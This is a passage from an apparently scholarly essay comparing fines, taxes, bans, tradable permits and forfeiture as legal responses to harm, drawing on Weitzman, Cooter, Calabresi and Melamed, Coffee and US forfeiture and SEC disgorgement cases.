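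Coca-Vila accepts that punishment should condemn, but thinks this objection misunderstands how a criminal fine works. His model is the day-fine, which many European courts use. The court first decides how many units the offence deserves, then sets the value of each unit according to the offender's income. Suppose two people each receive 60 units for the same theft. If a unit is €30 for the first and €300 for the second, they will pay €1,800 and €18,000. A day-fine therefore differs from a shop's price, which doesn't ordinarily depend on the customer's income.

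Coca-Vila sees the punishment as what the offender has to go without while paying. Money gives people the freedom to pursue almost any aim, and a day-fine paid in instalments reduces that freedom for a fixed time, as prison does more drastically. A court can set a longer period for a more serious crime, and could in principle set a fine that lasted for life.

Coca-Vila thinks the real weakness of fines is that a relative, friend or employer can pay them and leave the offender's life unchanged, whereas nobody can serve another person's prison sentence. He proposes making it a crime to pay someone else's fine. A company has no standard of living for a fine to reduce, and his proposal is hard to apply to one because, as Coffee pointed out, its shareholders, workers and customers may all bear part of the cost.

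Punishing repeat offenders more heavily can also make a fine look less like a price. The economist Eric Rasmusen, in *Law, Coercion, and Expression* (2017), recalls a test that Stigler suggested to him in 1990. A charge is a price if a person may repeat the act as often as he likes by paying each time, and a penalty if the state punishes repetition more heavily and tries to prevent it. By this test most parking tickets are prices and speeding tickets are penalties. If the factory pays the same $5,000 for every breach, its fine is close to a price.

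These replies answer the argument that a monetary penalty can never express condemnation. They are a weaker defense of flat fines that an offender can pay repeatedly with someone else's money, and many corporate fines are of this kind.

### Selling the right to pollute

The same objection arises when a government charges for permission instead of punishing. In 1990, as Congress was preparing to let power plants trade sulphur dioxide permits, the former senator Eugene McCarthy compared the plan to the medieval church's sale of indulgences, which reduced the punishment due for sins. According to McCarthy, William of Aquitaine founded the monastery at Cluny so that the monks would pray for his salvation while he continued to wage war and pillage. McCarthy thought a company was making the same arrangement if it paid for cleaner air elsewhere and kept polluting at home.

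The political philosopher Robert Goodin developed the comparison in *Selling Environmental Indulgences* (1994). One of his objections, summarised in *Market Based Solutions*, was that governments have no more right to sell permission to destroy nature than the church had to sell forgiveness, which only God could give. *The Ethics of Pollution Pricing* (Heutel and Kelleher, 2024) explains that Goodin also separated two defences of pollution charges. An economist who believes in a Pigouvian tax can say that the pollution remaining under it is the right amount. A more cautious economist says only that a charge is the cheapest way to reach a limit the public has chosen for other reasons. This second defence allows people to regret every tonne that remains, so it is less open to the complaint that economists have declared a wrong to be right.

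Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, made a related objection in 1997, when the United States wanted to let countries trade greenhouse gas emissions. He feared that trading would remove the stigma from polluting and let rich countries avoid their share of a common sacrifice. In later work, which Heutel and Kelleher quote, he wrote that "fines register moral disapproval, whereas fees are simply prices that imply no moral judgment." Heutel and Kelleher compare his complaint to the one against letting men pay to avoid military service, as the United States did during its Civil War. A man who pays has not done what citizens owed one another, even if the army may end up equally large.

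Economists reply that an ordinary legal limit also gives polluters permission. Conversable Economist's *Marketable Pollution Permits and Medieval Indulgences* (2020) points out that a limit gives each firm a right to pollute up to that amount. In the earlier example, the factory discharges 60 tonnes either way but pays for them only under the tax. If selling the right to discharge those tonnes condones the harm, giving the right away must condone it at least as much. *Smog for Sale* adds that firms polluted for free before tradable permits were introduced.

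The reply works for the first 60 tonnes but not for the next one. Under the limit, the sixty-first tonne is an offence whatever the factory offers to pay, while under the tax it costs another $40. Under a system of tradable permits, a plant still commits an offence if it emits more than its permits cover. Plants can buy permits from each other, but they can't buy an increase in the total. This should satisfy critics who want society to declare a limit on pollution that nobody may exceed. It won't satisfy Sandel, who thinks each rich country has a duty to cut its own emissions and can't hand that duty to someone else.

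Whether conduct must be condemned depends on the kind of harm. Sandel later accepted that emitting carbon dioxide isn't wrong in itself, since everyone does it by breathing, and that only excess is objectionable. If so, no particular tonne is wrongful, and a country that pays for an equal reduction elsewhere leaves the atmosphere no worse. Assault is different because there is no acceptable amount of it to divide among people.

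Another complaint is that charges favour the rich, who can afford to go on polluting. *The Morality of Market Mechanisms to Control Pollution*, an article in World Economics, rejects this, along with the claims that pollution is always immoral and that nobody should value nature in money. Heutel and Kelleher are more cautious and think the answer depends on how the government first distributes income, the burden of pollution and the revenue from the charge. They suggest that if a policy is effective and fair, citizens may do their part by paying.

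They also note that Goodin and Sandel both end up relying on consequences, since a society that prices pollution may come to treat nature as one commodity among others and then choose weaker targets. Jonathan Aldred similarly argues that putting a price on nature introduces a rival account of its value, even when officials adopted the price only to enforce a target. If pricing has these effects, they are a serious drawback of charging, but that is a claim about how people behave, and neither the comparison with indulgences nor the distinction between fines and fees can establish it.

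### Condemnation as a duty

According to Guenther, in *Criminal Law, Crime and Punishment*, the view that condemnation matters apart from its results arose partly as a moral protest against treating criminal law as a mere tool for reducing crime. Philosophers who hold this view disagree about who should receive the message, and Coca-Vila sets out the main positions. Duff wants the burden of punishment to focus the offender's attention on what he did, in the hope that he will repent. Bill Wringe thinks the state addresses the whole political community, to show that it takes its rules seriously. Hörnle thinks punishment reaffirms the victim's rights.

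Anderson and Pildes extended this thinking beyond punishment in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), arguing that a public act can be wrong because of the attitude it expresses, apart from any further harm it causes. They identified that attitude through the best interpretation of the act in its social context, which may differ from both what lawmakers intended and how people reacted. On this view, a law that separates people by race expresses contempt even if its drafters sincerely denied feeling any.

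Anderson had applied a similar view to the environment in 1995. As Heutel and Kelleher describe her argument, some goods deserve respect that rules out treating them as replaceable by anything of equal cash value. On this view, a person who would let a laboratory experiment on her pet for a high enough price doesn't value the pet in the right way. Anderson accepts that governments must make trade-offs, but wants them to protect some natural places completely so that people can value those places for their own sake.

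Sunstein agreed that laws make public statements, but gave those statements less weight. In *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), he focused mainly on how a law can change social norms, and he warned against supporting a law for its message if its consequences are bad. Suppose a complete ban on discharge led the factory to dump its waste secretly at night, causing more harm. Sunstein would count that against the ban even if everyone admired its principle.

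Matthew Adler, writing in the same year as Anderson and Pildes, argued against the claim that what a law means matters in itself. He took this to be a claim about meaning in the sense that sentences have meaning, and argued that such meaning has no moral weight of its own. An insulting law may humiliate people, encourage others to mistreat them or result from hostile motives. Each is a good reason to object to the law, but Adler thought the law's meaning adds no further reason.

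One way to test his argument is to imagine two towns with identical factories, rivers and payments. One town's statute calls the payment a tax and the other's calls it a fine, but nobody learns of the difference, and both legislatures cared equally about the river. Neither town seems to have treated its residents worse than the other.

Anderson and Pildes replied that people express attitudes through actions as well as language, as someone does by never visiting a sick friend. This is a fair answer, but it shifts attention from what a payment is called to the reasons behind it. On their own view, a government that taxes a pollutant out of concern for its victims, sets the rate carefully and measures every tonne could show those victims more respect than one that bans the pollutant but never sends an inspector.

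The duty to condemn is more convincing for a crime such as rape. A victim who learned that the state had only charged her attacker a fee would have good reason to feel that it held her in contempt. Adler could count her distress as an effect of the policy, and so could a thorough economist, though most economic models of fines leave it out. It remains disputed whether the state would have wronged her if she had never found out. The answer rarely affects decisions about taxes and bans, because governments announce them publicly and the people affected usually find out.

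A state's duty to condemn does not by itself imply a duty to punish. Christopher Bennett argues that the severity of a punishment communicates how sorry the offender ought to be. Chau (2016), in *Bennett's Expressive Justification of Punishment*, objects that Bennett has not shown punishment to be the only adequate symbol. A public verdict might condemn an offender without imposing any hardship. Coca-Vila notes that defenders of punishment usually answer that current convention requires something harsher than words. This answer makes the duty to punish depend on customs that could change.

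### How a law can work without punishing anyone

Whether or not the state has a duty to condemn harmful conduct, condemnation would be useful if it changed behaviour more cheaply than police and prisons do. McAdams explains how it might in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), which Rasmusen reviews. He accepts that law works largely by coercion, but argues that it can also affect people who care only about their own interests by helping them coordinate and by giving them information.

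Coordination matters when each person's best choice depends on what others will do. Suppose two drivers reach a junction at the same time. Going first while the other waits is worth 3 to a driver, waiting while the other goes is worth 1, both waiting is worth 0, and a crash is worth −10 to each. Each driver should do the opposite of what he expects the other to do. There are two stable outcomes, one with each driver going first, and the danger is that the drivers expect different ones. A give-way sign on one road solves the problem without any police, because each driver then knows what the other is likely to do and has no reason to ignore the sign.

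An announcement can't solve every problem this way. If many factories share a river, each may save money by discharging waste into it, whatever the others do. Telling them all to stop doesn't change that, so a rule needs some pressure behind it. Rasmusen makes the same point with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither confesses than if both do.

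Ordinary people can sometimes provide the pressure to obey a rule. In *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law*, Cooter (2000) describes a Berkeley, California, ordinance that required owners to clean up after their dogs. The pavements became much cleaner, although officials never issued a citation. Cooter argues that as more people obey such a rule, they grow bolder about complaining to those who don't, which makes obeying more attractive relative to disobeying.

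In Cooter's illustration, if people expect fewer than 20 percent of dog owners to clean up after their dogs, there are too few complaints to make the effort worthwhile, and compliance falls towards zero. If they expect more than that, complaints lead more owners to clean up until compliance settles at about 50 percent. An ordinance can therefore move a town past this tipping point by persuading enough people that others will obey, even though it changes nobody's legal costs in practice. Cooter says the same happened when American airports put up signs forbidding smoking.

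This works only if people believe the announcement and are ready to complain. Cooter notes that smokers in France often ignored similar signs, and that Americans ignored the national ban on alcohol. He advises officials to wait until conditions are right before announcing such a rule. But timing also weakens his examples, because a council usually forbids something after opinion has begun to turn against it. Some of the improvement in Berkeley might have come without the ordinance, and Cooter does not compare Berkeley with a similar town without one.

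McAdams's other mechanism is information. Legislators may know more than most citizens about how dangerous an activity is, so a new ban can lead people to revise their estimate of the risk. People can also learn from a law what their neighbours think. If an elected council forbids smoking in restaurants, a smoker may infer that more people object to smoke than he thought, and stop to avoid their disapproval. Neither effect requires people to believe they have a duty to obey.

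Frederick Schauer, whose *The Force of Law* (2015) Rasmusen reviews alongside McAdams's book, is more sceptical. Hart imagined a "puzzled man" who wants to do the right thing and needs only to learn from the law what that is. Schauer doubts that there are many such people, because he thinks most decide what is right first and then check whether the law will punish them. But he counts shame and loss of reputation as forms of coercion, so the smoker who fears his neighbours fits his account. He and McAdams therefore agree about more of the facts than their books' titles suggest. They differ most over how often a law can change behaviour with little official enforcement, and a few examples about dogs and cigarettes are not enough to resolve that disagreement.

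### Whether a tax could do the same

A tax is poorly suited to coordination. Suppose the government charges both drivers at the junction for going first. If the charge is below 3, the two stable outcomes remain and neither driver knows which to expect. If it is above 3, both drivers wait and neither gains anything. The drivers' problem is settling who goes first, and no uniform charge does that. A single tradable right to go first would solve it, since only one driver could hold the right at a time.

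The public can sometimes learn more about a risk from a tax than from a ban. A ban on discharge shows that lawmakers think the harm is unacceptable, whereas people can infer from a tax of $40 a tonne how large officials think the harm is. They can infer this only if they know that officials based the rate on the harm, and governments also tax things to raise money. A driver who sees petrol duty rise can't tell whether scientists have discovered a new danger in exhaust fumes or the treasury needs money. The government could make the reason clearer by publishing its estimate of the harm and changing the rate only when that estimate changes. This would matter most for risks that the public can't judge for itself, including those from dangerous AI capabilities.

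A tax is usually weaker evidence of public disapproval than a ban. A legislature that bans a product gives up tax revenue and faces opposition from people who want to buy it, so citizens can infer that public feeling against the product is strong. A legislature that taxes the product allows it and gains revenue, which it may come to depend on. Still, a heavy new tax on a product after a public campaign against it would give people evidence of their neighbours' views that a law limiting its hours of sale might not.

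A charge could achieve less than an unenforced ban even if it takes compliance past Cooter's tipping point. Suppose that a town charges owners who leave dog mess on the pavement, and that the charge alone persuades 25 percent of them to clean up. That is more than the 20 percent needed for neighbours' complaints to raise compliance to 50 percent, as they would after a ban. But an owner who has paid can answer that he has done all the town asks, and a neighbour who accepts this has no reason to keep objecting. If the complaints stop, compliance would stay at 25 percent, compared with 50 percent under an unenforced ban.

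## When to charge and when to forbid

Some economists and lawyers think that neither charging nor forbidding is better in general, and that the choice depends on what officials can find out and how quickly the harm grows as people do more of the activity. For example, a council that tells owners to clean up after their dogs knows what it wants them to do, but an official who limits a factory to 60 tonnes of waste has to work out the number and may get it wrong.

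### Knowing the harm or knowing the conduct

According to a summary of Cooter's article hosted by the Cato Institute, officials should set a price if they can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity is best, and impose a sanction if they know what people ought to do but can't measure the harm. If they could learn either the size of the harm or what people ought to do at some expense, they should choose the instrument that relies on whichever costs less to learn.

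The rule follows from Cooter's prediction that people respond to the size of a price, but when the law sets a limit, they respond to where the limit is. If a tax is based on a bad estimate of the harm, every firm will do too much or too little of the activity. A penalty can be a rough guess, as long as it is large enough and the limit is in the right place.

When a contractor uses explosives to clear rock near houses, a court can add up the cost of cracked walls and broken windows, but it has little idea whether blasting is better than digging at that site. If the law makes the contractor pay for all the damage, however careful he was, he has a reason to compare the two methods himself. If a surgeon doesn't wash her hands between patients, everyone in the hospital knows what she should have done. But nobody can say how much harm one lapse did, because patients catch infections in many ways,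 so the hospital does better to forbid such lapses than to charge for them. Cooter made the same distinction within accident law, classing strict liability, which the contractor faces, as a price and liability for negligence as a sanction.

The rule is less helpful when officials know neither the harm nor how much use is best. With a new chemical or a new kind of AI model, they may have only poor estimates of both. They then need to know whether charging or forbidding does less damage when the estimates are wrong.

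### Fixing the price or the quantity

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman analyzed the choice between a tax and a limit when officials are unsure what it costs a firm to comply. He thought most Western economists had a vague preference for prices that their own theory did little to support. If officials knew everything, they could get the same result with a tax or a limit, and in principle they need the same facts to set either one correctly. He also pointed out that large companies rarely run their divisions by setting internal prices. Ford and General Motors had tried it on a small scale and gone back to ordinary planning.

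Suppose officials believe, as before, that the first tonne of waste the factory discharges saves it $100 in treatment costs. In fact it saves either $120 or $80, with equal probability, and the saving still falls by a dollar with each further tonne. Each tonne does $40 of harm. Under a tax of $40 a tonne, the factory discharges 80 tonnes if treatment is expensive and 40 if it is cheap. Under a limit of 60 tonnes, it discharges 60 in both cases.

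If treatment is expensive, the limit prevents the factory from discharging another 20 tonnes. Discharging them would have saved it $40 to $60 a tonne, or $1,000 in total, and done $800 of harm, so the limit wastes $200. If treatment is cheap, the limit allows 20 tonnes that save the factory only $600 and do $800 of harm, which again wastes $200. The tax avoids the loss in both cases, so it is better by $200 a month.

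Now suppose the river absorbs the first 40 tonnes harmlessly, and each tonne after that does $2 more harm than the one before. The sixtieth tonne still does $40 of harm, so on the officials' estimates the best limit is still 60 tonnes and the best tax is still $40. Under the tax, the factory again discharges either 80 tonnes or 40. If it discharges 80, the last 20 tonnes save it $1,000 but do $1,200 of harm. If it discharges 40, it spends $600 treating 20 tonnes that would have done only $400 of harm. The tax is now $200 worse than the limit in either case.

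Weitzman's formula covers both examples. He measured the desirable side of an activity, so his letters differ from those in the earlier tax formula. Here *q* is the number of tonnes the factory treats, *C* is the cost of treating them and *B* is the benefit to the town. The advantage of a price over a quantity is

Δ = σ²(C″ + B″) / (2C″²)

σ² is the variance of the officials' error about marginal cost, which is the average squared error. They are wrong by $20 in either direction, so σ² is 400. *C*″ is how much the cost of treating one more tonne rises with each tonne treated, which is 1. *B*″ is the corresponding change in the benefit of treating one more tonne, which is 0 in the first example and −2 in the second. The formula gives an advantage of 400 × 1/2 = $200 in the first example and 400 × (−1)/2 = −$200 in the second.

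A tax is better if the cost of each further reduction rises faster than its benefit falls, and a limit is better if the benefit falls faster. Greater uncertainty about costs doesn't change which is better, but it increases the loss from choosing the wrong one. In general, the formula is an approximation that works when errors are fairly small.

Uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula. If each tonne in the first example really does $60 of harm, the tax and the limit both allow too much discharge, and the mistake costs the same on average under each. Cooter, by contrast, would have officials forbid conduct when they can't measure its harm, because they can sometimes know the right level of conduct without calculating it, as the hospital does. Weitzman assumes that officials calculate that level from the costs and the harm, so a mistake about the harm puts the limit in the wrong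 place too.

Uncertainty about harm does affect the choice between a tax and a limit if the harm rises and falls with the cost of compliance. In a drought, for example, waste treatment may become more expensive for a factory when the river can absorb less waste. A tax would then lead the factory to discharge more at the worst time, which favours a limit.

Weitzman also accepted that practical matters outside his formula could decide the choice. One of his examples was an open-pit mine whose waste seeps into the ground. Officials can hardly measure the seepage to tax it, but they can easily check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. This is close to Cooter's rule, since officials can observe the conduct more easily than the harm.

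### Harm past a threshold

The case for a limit is strongest where harm jumps at a certain point, such as the level of pollution that, in Weitzman's example, makes a river just unfit for swimming. Suppose the town's waterworks can handle 60 tonnes of waste a month at no cost, but must close for the month if the factory discharges more, which costs the town $10,000. A limit of 60 tonnes keeps the waterworks open and lets the factory discharge as much as it can without causing harm. Under a tax of $40, the factory has an even chance of discharging 80 tonnes and forcing the waterworks to close. To be safe, officials would have to raise the tax to $60. If treatment then turned out to be cheap, the factory would cut its discharge to 20 tonnes, spending $1,600 on treatment that benefited nobody.

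Weitzman's starkest example was an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. An official could offer a price for each flight and see how many airlines responded. But too few planes would be a disaster and extra ones would be useless, so it is better to order particular airlines to send them, even if others could have done so more cheaply.

He also noticed that a badly chosen price can be disastrous in more situations than a badly chosen quantity. If each tonne costs barely more to treat than the last, a tax set slightly too low can lead the factory to treat almost nothing. An official who doesn't know how fast costs and harm rise therefore has some reason to prefer a limit.

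But a limit protects the waterworks only if officials know roughly where the threshold is. If the waterworks fails at 55 tonnes, a factory that discharges its full 60 will close it every month, whereas under the $40 tax the factory would stay below the threshold half the time. Officials can leave a margin by setting the limit at 50 tonnes, but they may then be forbidding some harmless discharge. A cap on the computing power used to train AI models would also require knowing roughly where the danger begins. The choice between a tax and a limit also depends on how quickly officials can correct a mistake. If they could revise either one continually and firms responded at once, Weitzman's reason for preferring one to the other would disappear.

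The harm may also cross borders. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that when governments set policy separately and their uncertainties are independent, each does best by applying the original test to its own costs and benefits. The result may not be best for all of them together. Harm to one country's citizens rises less steeply than harm to everyone, so a government that counts only its own citizens may choose a tax where a shared limit would be better.

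### What trading adds to a cap

A tax can do better than fixed limits when there are several polluters. Suppose that four factories, each a quarter the size of the original, share the river with gradually rising harm, and that officials make the same $20 error about each one independently. Under a tax, one factory is likely to discharge more than expected while another discharges less, so the total stays closer to 60 tonnes. Weitzman's formula for several producers then gives the tax a $100 advantage over separate fixed limits, instead of a $200 disadvantage.

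Trading lets the factories adjust in the same way while keeping the total at exactly 60 tonnes. In this example, the cap with trading is worth $150 more than the separate limits and $50 more than the tax.

This works because all four factories discharge into the same river. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's comparison and finds that fixed limits can be better than tradable ones when a reduction in one place doesn't fully make up for the lack of one in another. If the benefits in each place are independent, tradable permits are never the best instrument. With four rivers and four waterworks, for instance, trading could keep the total at 60 tonnes and still overload one of the rivers. The acid rain programme had a milder form of this problem when eastern plants bought permits from western ones.

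Critics such as Sandel would object that a cap with trading still sells the act. Weitzman's formula can't settle that objection, because it compares two ways of reducing an activity that officials have already decided to allow to some extent. But officials can use it to calculate the cost of respecting the objection. In the example, a government that found trading offensive could forbid it and lose $150 a month. Weitzman hoped the formula would serve as a benchmark for weighing reasons that economists leave out.

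Even then, each factory could discharge up to its limit. Economists would support a cap of zero only if the first tonne of discharge did more harm than good.

### Who can give permission

The law can let the victim of a harmful activity waive a ban on it. Calabresi and Melamed built their framework on entitlements, which are the law's decisions about whose interest prevails when two conflict. Suppose a factory wants to discharge waste into a town's water, and the law gives the town a right to clean water. The law must still decide how to protect that right. Under a property rule, the factory may discharge only if the town agrees, at a price the town accepts. Under a liability rule, the factory may discharge without the town's consent if it pays a sum set by a court or other public body. If the right is inalienable, the factory may not discharge even if the town is willing to sell its consent.

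A tax on pollution resembles a liability rule, because officials set the amount the polluter pays. A prohibition can follow a property rule, if the people it protects are free to sell their right to be protected, or an inalienability rule, if they are not.

Property rules work well where the parties can bargain easily. To show how bargaining can fail, Calabresi and Melamed described a town that wants to turn land owned by 1,000 people into a park. Each owner values his plot at $8,000, and each of the 100,000 townspeople would pay $100 for the park, so the land is worth $8 million to its owners and $10 million to the town. But an owner may hold out for a larger share of the $2 million difference, and residents may pretend not to care about the park, hoping others will pay. If the state instead forces the owners to sell at a price it sets, the park can go ahead, although an owner who is attached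 to his land may receive too little.

Where pollution has too many victims for bargaining, Calabresi and Melamed would use a liability rule if nobody knows whether the polluter or the victims can avoid the harm more cheaply. If the state is sure the polluter can, it may as well forbid the pollution and save the expense of valuing the damage. A liability rule can also work in reverse, letting a town stop a factory from polluting if it compensates the owner. They thought this might be fairer where the factory employed poor workers and its smoke bothered rich homeowners.

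Calabresi and Melamed gave several reasons for making a right inalienable. A sale may injure so many outsiders that no buyer would pay for all the harm, in which case calculating a price is a waste of effort. Or there may be no objective way to measure the harm. If a man sells himself into slavery, other people may be distressed, and the state can only ignore their distress or forbid the sale. The two also suggested that pollution could pose a similar problem if it left future generations with damage they couldn't reverse. They thought a general ban on pollution was unrealistic, but accepted that such concerns could justify limiting its level.

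Calabresi and Melamed counted moral distress as a harm, which brings part of the case for condemnation into economics. This won't satisfy people who think slavery would be just as wrong if nobody else minded. Calabresi and Melamed also warned that a ban may serve interests its supporters don't mention. A rule that stops a town from selling its right to clean beaches might protect the residents, but it might also preserve a resort for the rich and put the residents out of work.

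Calabresi and Melamed explained criminal penalties much as Posner later did, as a way to stop thieves from taking things instead of buying them. In their terms, the penalty adds an "undefinable kicker" to the value of what the thief took, so that people can't turn property rules into liability rules whenever they like.

### Beginning with a warning

Officials can also wait to see how a firm behaves before deciding how to treat it. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and turn to harsher measures only if a firm fails to cooperate. They drew the measures as a pyramid, with the ones regulators should use most often at the bottom. Their best-known version has persuasion at the base, then warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the top, licence revocation.

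An inspector who found the factory discharging 65 tonnes would first explain the limit and discuss how to meet it. If the factory exceeded the limit again, it would receive a written warning and then a civil penalty. The managers would be prosecuted only after ignoring all of this, when the public would have good reason to see them as defiant and not just careless. If they began to cooperate, the inspector would return to milder measures. Severe penalties matter even when unused, because managers listen more carefully to an inspector who could eventually close the plant.

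This approach reserves condemnation for the firms that most deserve it. But it requires the regulator to deal with the same firm repeatedly, and it assumes that society can tolerate the first few breaches. If the first breach could poison thousands of people, a warning letter would come too late, and the regulator would have to inspect the plant before it opened or begin with a severe penalty.

### When civil and criminal penalties overlap

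A pyramid also lets officials choose between civil and criminal penalties for much the same conduct. Coffee (1992), in *Paradigms Lost*, argued that such overlap weakens the criminal law. Using Cooter's terms, he argued that civil law should price conduct with some social value and criminal law should prohibit conduct with none. The best amount of fraud is zero, he wrote, whereas an industrial society can't avoid some pollution. He would therefore make fraud a crime and leave negligent pollution to civil penalties.

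Coffee thought that society has only a limited capacity to focus blame, and that governments waste it by making every breach of a regulation a crime. According to one estimate he cited, more than 300,000 US federal regulations carried criminal penalties. He wanted civil penalties to replace criminal charges for technical breaches. The legal scholar Kenneth Mann, to whom he was replying, hoped that prosecutors would bring fewer criminal cases if they could also seek punitive civil penalties for the same conduct, but Coffee expected this overlap to expand the criminal law.

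Coffee also feared that criminal penalties would lower the standards they enforced. Civil law can hold a trustee to a higher standard than ordinary honesty because nobody goes to prison for falling slightly short. If prosecutors regularly enforced the ethical codes of lawyers' associations, he predicted, the associations would soon write less demanding codes.

Coffee (1991) argued in *Does "Unlawful" Mean "Criminal"?* that people obey criminal law partly because they think its rules are legitimate, and that the law often refuses to weigh the offender's gain because doing so might undercut its moral message. He thought this legitimacy and moral message were at risk, and he doubted that legislatures or constitutional challenges would restore the line between civil and criminal law. But he thought judges could still preserve it at sentencing by asking whether a rule was meant to price conduct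 or prohibit it.

Coffee's argument depends on the prediction that people will think less badly of a convicted fraudster if the courts also convict firms for paperwork errors. If he is right, a government that mixes prices with prohibitions has to keep them visibly separate. It could treat the factory's first tonne over the limit as a civil matter and prosecute the managers only if they carried on after a formal order to stop. Each penalty would then apply to different conduct. People downstream might still object that the law condemned the managers for disobeying an official rather than for polluting the river.

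## What forfeiture adds to a fine

Forfeiture seems to condemn a harmful act more directly than a fine does, because the state takes either what the offender gained from the act or what he used to commit it. It also looks less like a price, which people pay because they expect to keep something worth more to them. Under the $40 tax, the factory keeps $1,800 of the $4,200 a month it saves by discharging. It would keep none of those savings if the discharge were illegal and the state took the gains.

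### Gains and instruments

When a state takes an offender's gains, it denies that they were ever rightfully his. It also stops him from using part of the proceeds to pay for the offence and keeping the rest. But forfeiture alone is weak condemnation. A thief who has to return a stolen watch loses nothing he was entitled to, and few people would call that punishment. Feinberg thought that compensation expressed little of what punishment does, and giving up a gain is closer to compensation than to punishment.

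Forfeiture of an instrument takes something the offender may have owned lawfully, such as the truck he used to dump waste. It leaves him worse off than if he had never offended, and without the means of doing it again. Coca-Vila's worry that a friend or employer will pay an offender's fine applies less here, because nobody else can surrender the truck for him. A friend could still buy him another.

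Confiscating a truck used for illegal dumping prevents further dumping only if the truck is hard to replace. An offender who can quickly hire another loses only the value of the truck. That value depends on what he drove and need not reflect how much harm he did.

### Why taking the gain is not enough

Taking exactly what offenders gained removes their financial reason to offend only if the state always catches them. Suppose a firm makes $1 million from an illegal act and inspectors detect one such act in four. Forfeiture then costs the firm $0.25 million on average, so it still expects to come out $0.75 million ahead. In general, a firm that gains *g* and is caught with probability *p* expects to keep (1 − *p*)*g*.

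To remove the whole expected profit, the state has to take *g*/*p*, which here is $4 million. It could take the $1 million gain and add a $3 million fine. The formula is the economists' optimal fine with the offender's gain in place of the harm, because the aim is to stop the act altogether.

Taking the instrument narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Suppose the firm makes $1 million from each load of waste it dumps, using a $200,000 truck it can't replace. It keeps dumping until inspectors catch it and take the truck, on average at the fourth load. If the state takes the truck and the gain from the last load, the firm keeps $3 million from the first three. If investigators can trace those loads and the state takes those gains too, the firm ends up $200,000 worse off than if it had never started. Forfeiture of gains therefore deters far better when it covers an offender's whole history than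 when it covers only the act that led to the arrest.

### Surrendering profits to the securities regulator

American courts have argued for a decade about how much the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, can take through disgorgement, a civil order to surrender unlawful profits. According to Morgan Lewis' *A Unanimous Supreme Court Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers* (2026), the Supreme Court held in 2017 that disgorgement counted as a "penalty" under a five-year time limit, so the SEC could not reach older profits. Congress later extended this to ten years for deliberate fraud. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Court accepted disgorgement as a traditional remedy for unjust gains, provided that it did not exceed the wrongdoer's net profits and was awarded for victims.

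The latest ruling is *Sripetch v. SEC*, from June 2026. Ongkaruck Sripetch had pleaded guilty to selling unregistered securities in a penny-stock scheme (Newsday, 2026). He received 21 months in prison, and a court also ordered him to repay more than $3 million, including interest. Sripetch argued that the SEC first had to prove that investors had lost money. Lower courts had disagreed with one another on this question, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him.

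*Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026) quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's explanation that "traditional equitable principles" don't require a financial loss before a court can award unjust profits. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) adds that the Court dismissed the worry that the SEC would use this power against purely technical violations. The defendant, Sripetch, had not disputed that he had invaded his victims' legal rights.

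The ruling follows Cooter's distinction between compensating a victim and removing an injurer's gain. If disgorgement depended on losses, a fraudster whose investors broke even could keep his profits. Without the interest, an offender would also have had free use of the money for years. But neither the $3 million nor the interest accounts for frauds the SEC never discovers. Sripetch's prison sentence supplied the additional deterrence and most of the condemnation.

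Katten's *The Supreme Court Rejects Further Limits on SEC Disgorgement* (2026) lists questions the Court left open, including whether the money still has to go to victims and whether the SEC can demand it when paying investors isn't feasible. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in a concurrence that Congress had made disgorgement a remedy that entitles a defendant to a jury. If the government may keep the money, disgorgement will look more like a fine and less like the correction of a wrong.

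### A Pontiac, a cash hoard and a Land Rover

Courts have had more trouble with forfeiture of instruments, the property used in an offence, because it can hurt people who did little or nothing wrong. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), police caught John Bennis with a prostitute in a Pontiac that he owned jointly with his wife, Tina, and that the couple had recently bought for $600. A court convicted him of gross indecency, and Michigan took the car as a public nuisance. Tina Bennis had not known what her husband was doing and asked for her share of the car's value. The Supreme Court ruled against her by five votes to four. The majority relied on a long line of cases in which an owner's innocence was no defence, and reasoned that forfeiture could deter misuse of property even when it was not meant to punish.

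The state can't have expressed condemnation of Tina Bennis by taking the car, because nobody claimed she had done anything wrong. It may have condemned her husband, but it had already done so by convicting him. Taking the car also did little to remove his means of repeating the offence, since the couple owned another one.

*United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) concerned a man who tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without filing the report that the law required for any sum above $10,000. The money was lawfully his, and he was taking it abroad to repay a debt. He pleaded guilty, and the statute called for forfeiture of the full amount. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the forfeiture was a punishment and that taking the full amount would violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines, because it would be grossly disproportionate to the offence. The maximum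 fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000, about a seventieth of what the government wanted. The Court also rejected the argument that the cash was an instrument of the crime, because the crime was failing to report it.

In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the state tried to take a Land Rover from Tyson Timbs, who had pleaded guilty to selling heroin. Timbs had bought it for about $42,000 with money from his father's life insurance, and the maximum fine for his offence was $10,000. The Supreme Court used the case to hold for the first time that the ban on excessive fines binds the states (O'Hear, 2024, *Can the Excessive Fines Clause Mitigate the LFO Crisis?*). Indiana's courts later found the forfeiture excessive, and Timbs kept the car.

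These cases suggest that taking a thing doesn't automatically condemn more than charging a sum. A dealer who had made the same sales on foot would have deserved the same blame but had no Land Rover to lose. The cases also show that a government can't use forfeiture to condemn without accepting the legal limits on punishment. Bajakajian kept most of his money because the Court regarded the forfeiture as a punishment, which has to fit the offence. A government that wants to avoid that test has to argue that it is only removing a nuisance or recovering what the owner had no right to, and by arguing either it gives up much of its claim to be condemning anyone.

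### Guilty things and police budgets

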